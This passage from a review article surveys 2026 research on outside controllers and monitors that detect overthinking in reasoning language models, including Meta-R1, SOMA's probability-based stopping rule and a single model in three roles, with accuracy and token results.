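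Dong and colleagues also tested the smaller supervisor with each stage removed in turn. Without the checks during reasoning, accuracy on word problems fell from 95.9% to 94.5%, close to the unmodified reasoner's 94.2%. The checks therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, while most of the reduction in tokens came from planning and the step limit.

Extra reasoning can't explain these gains, because the reasoner wrote less. But a separate supervisor may not be essential. With the 32-billion-parameter reasoner, Meta-R1 averaged 89.5%, while a method with no supervisor averaged 89.2% using about as many tokens. All three problem sets were mathematical, so we don't know whether the benefit carries over to other subjects.

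### SOMA

In October, *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system whose supervisor only returns a probability, unlike Meta-R1's, which writes advice. The supervisor is a commercial model called Jev, which reads a text and estimates how likely a given statement about it is to be true. The system pauses the reasoning model about every 256 tokens and gives Jev the problem and the recent reasoning. To detect overthinking, it has Jev estimate how likely it is that the model has reached an answer and "keeps re-verifying it without naming any specific remaining concern".

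A simple rule turns these estimates into action. After each pause, the running score *S* becomes

max(0, *S* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

where *p* is Jev's probability. An estimate of 0.8 adds 1.39, and one of 0.3 subtracts 0.85. The first time the score rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder into the trace, asking the model to consider whether its recent checks are useful, and resets the score. If the behavior continues and the score reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. With a threshold of 4, three estimates of 0.8 in a row would be enough.

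Qian and colleagues tested two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. SOMA cut reasoning tokens by 36% for Qwen3 and 16% for a Llama model trained on R1's output, compared with the same models running alone. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 91.0% to 91.3% for Qwen3 and from 84.4% to 84.8% for the Llama model.

They then changed the statement to detect when a model had identified a flaw in a problem but was still trying to solve it. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction had no last term. Qwen3 identified this immediately, but without SOMA it assumed a value and answered after 6,148 tokens, while with SOMA it abstained after 1,392.

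Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 70.5% to 87.2% for Qwen3 and from 38.2% to 59.4% for the Llama model. Both models also wrongly declined more answerable questions, up from 2.4% to 8.0% for Qwen3 and from 2.1% to 4.8% for Llama. For Qwen3, that means nearly 100 more correct refusals and about 33 more mistaken ones.

Reminders alone barely changed Qwen3's abstention rate and slightly lowered Llama's, so the improvement came from taking the decision away from the model. A better monitor didn't cause the improvement either. Another method, which triggered abstention with a probe on the reasoning model's own activations, did about as well as SOMA for Qwen3, at 86.5% with fewer mistaken refusals, and better for Llama, at 67.6%.

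The savings don't include the compute used to run Jev. A trace of 2,700 tokens, about Qwen3's average with SOMA, would need around ten calls to Jev, which reads up to 2,048 tokens each time. The researchers didn't measure running time, so SOMA may not use less compute or run faster overall.

The same watcher and rule handled both problems without training, which is a form of transfer. But for each problem, a person had to write the statement and the reminder, and the researchers had to set a threshold for each model using sample questions. So a person supplied the knowledge of how the model tends to go wrong, which Flavell counts as part of metacognition.

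### One model in three roles

The controller can be the same model that does the reasoning. In *Beyond Meta-Reasoning*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one unchanged model as a reasoner, a monitor that looks for the first suspicious step, and a controller that accepts the answer, patches it or orders a new attempt. After each batch of problems, the system condensed what had worked and what had failed into notes for later problems.

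One test used the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 7.7% of these puzzles with one chain of thought and 27.0% by voting among several. The new system, with its three roles and notes, raised that to 88.7% while using nearly the same number of tokens per puzzle as voting (2,479 versus 2,461). On MATH-500, the new system scored 85.1% with 1,631 tokens, while voting scored 78.9% with 3,200.

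The notes also let the system learn from earlier problems of the same kind, so the roles aren't the only difference. The results still count against the idea that monitoring requires a second network, because the same next-token predictor did all three jobs when given different instructions and a fresh look at the trace.

### Will better models still need a controller?

Outside controllers may be a stopgap. Jev reads only the problem and the trace, so it has no information that the reasoning model lacks. Meta-R1's smaller supervisor is at most about a tenth the size of the model it advises, so a large model could presumably learn to run the same checks on itself. Some commercial models of 2026 already do part of this without a controller, for example by skipping reasoning on easy prompts or declining to guess.

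However, the benefit of a controller doesn't clearly shrink as models get better. With its larger supervisor, Meta-R1 removed 19% of the 14-billion-parameter model's errors and 17% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. The metacognitive harness improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than either. At high effort, Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of late 2026, sometimes starts other agents to review its work.

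Training may also have limits. After ESMA, all seven models that Park and colleagues tested scored between 0.88 and 1.02 on trivia, whatever their size or starting score. One that started at 0.90 reached only 0.95. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same without ESMA. A model at this level can still claim to know the answers to about 30% of the questions it gets wrong.

As models improve, controllers like Jev are more likely to become unnecessary than verifiers like proof checkers or unit tests. A controller that reads only the trace helps the model use information it already has, and training can teach the model to do this itself. A verifier adds information and can catch a mistake that the model would repeat every time it checked its own work. Developers may still keep controllers for convenience, because giving SOMA a new behavior to watch for takes a few sentences, far less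 work than retraining a model.

To find out whether controllers are becoming unnecessary, researchers could add the same controller to successive generations of a model and count the compute used by both model and controller. Models trained with a reward for honest confidence would be especially useful to include. If the controller's benefit disappeared in those models, training would have supplied what the controller had been adding.
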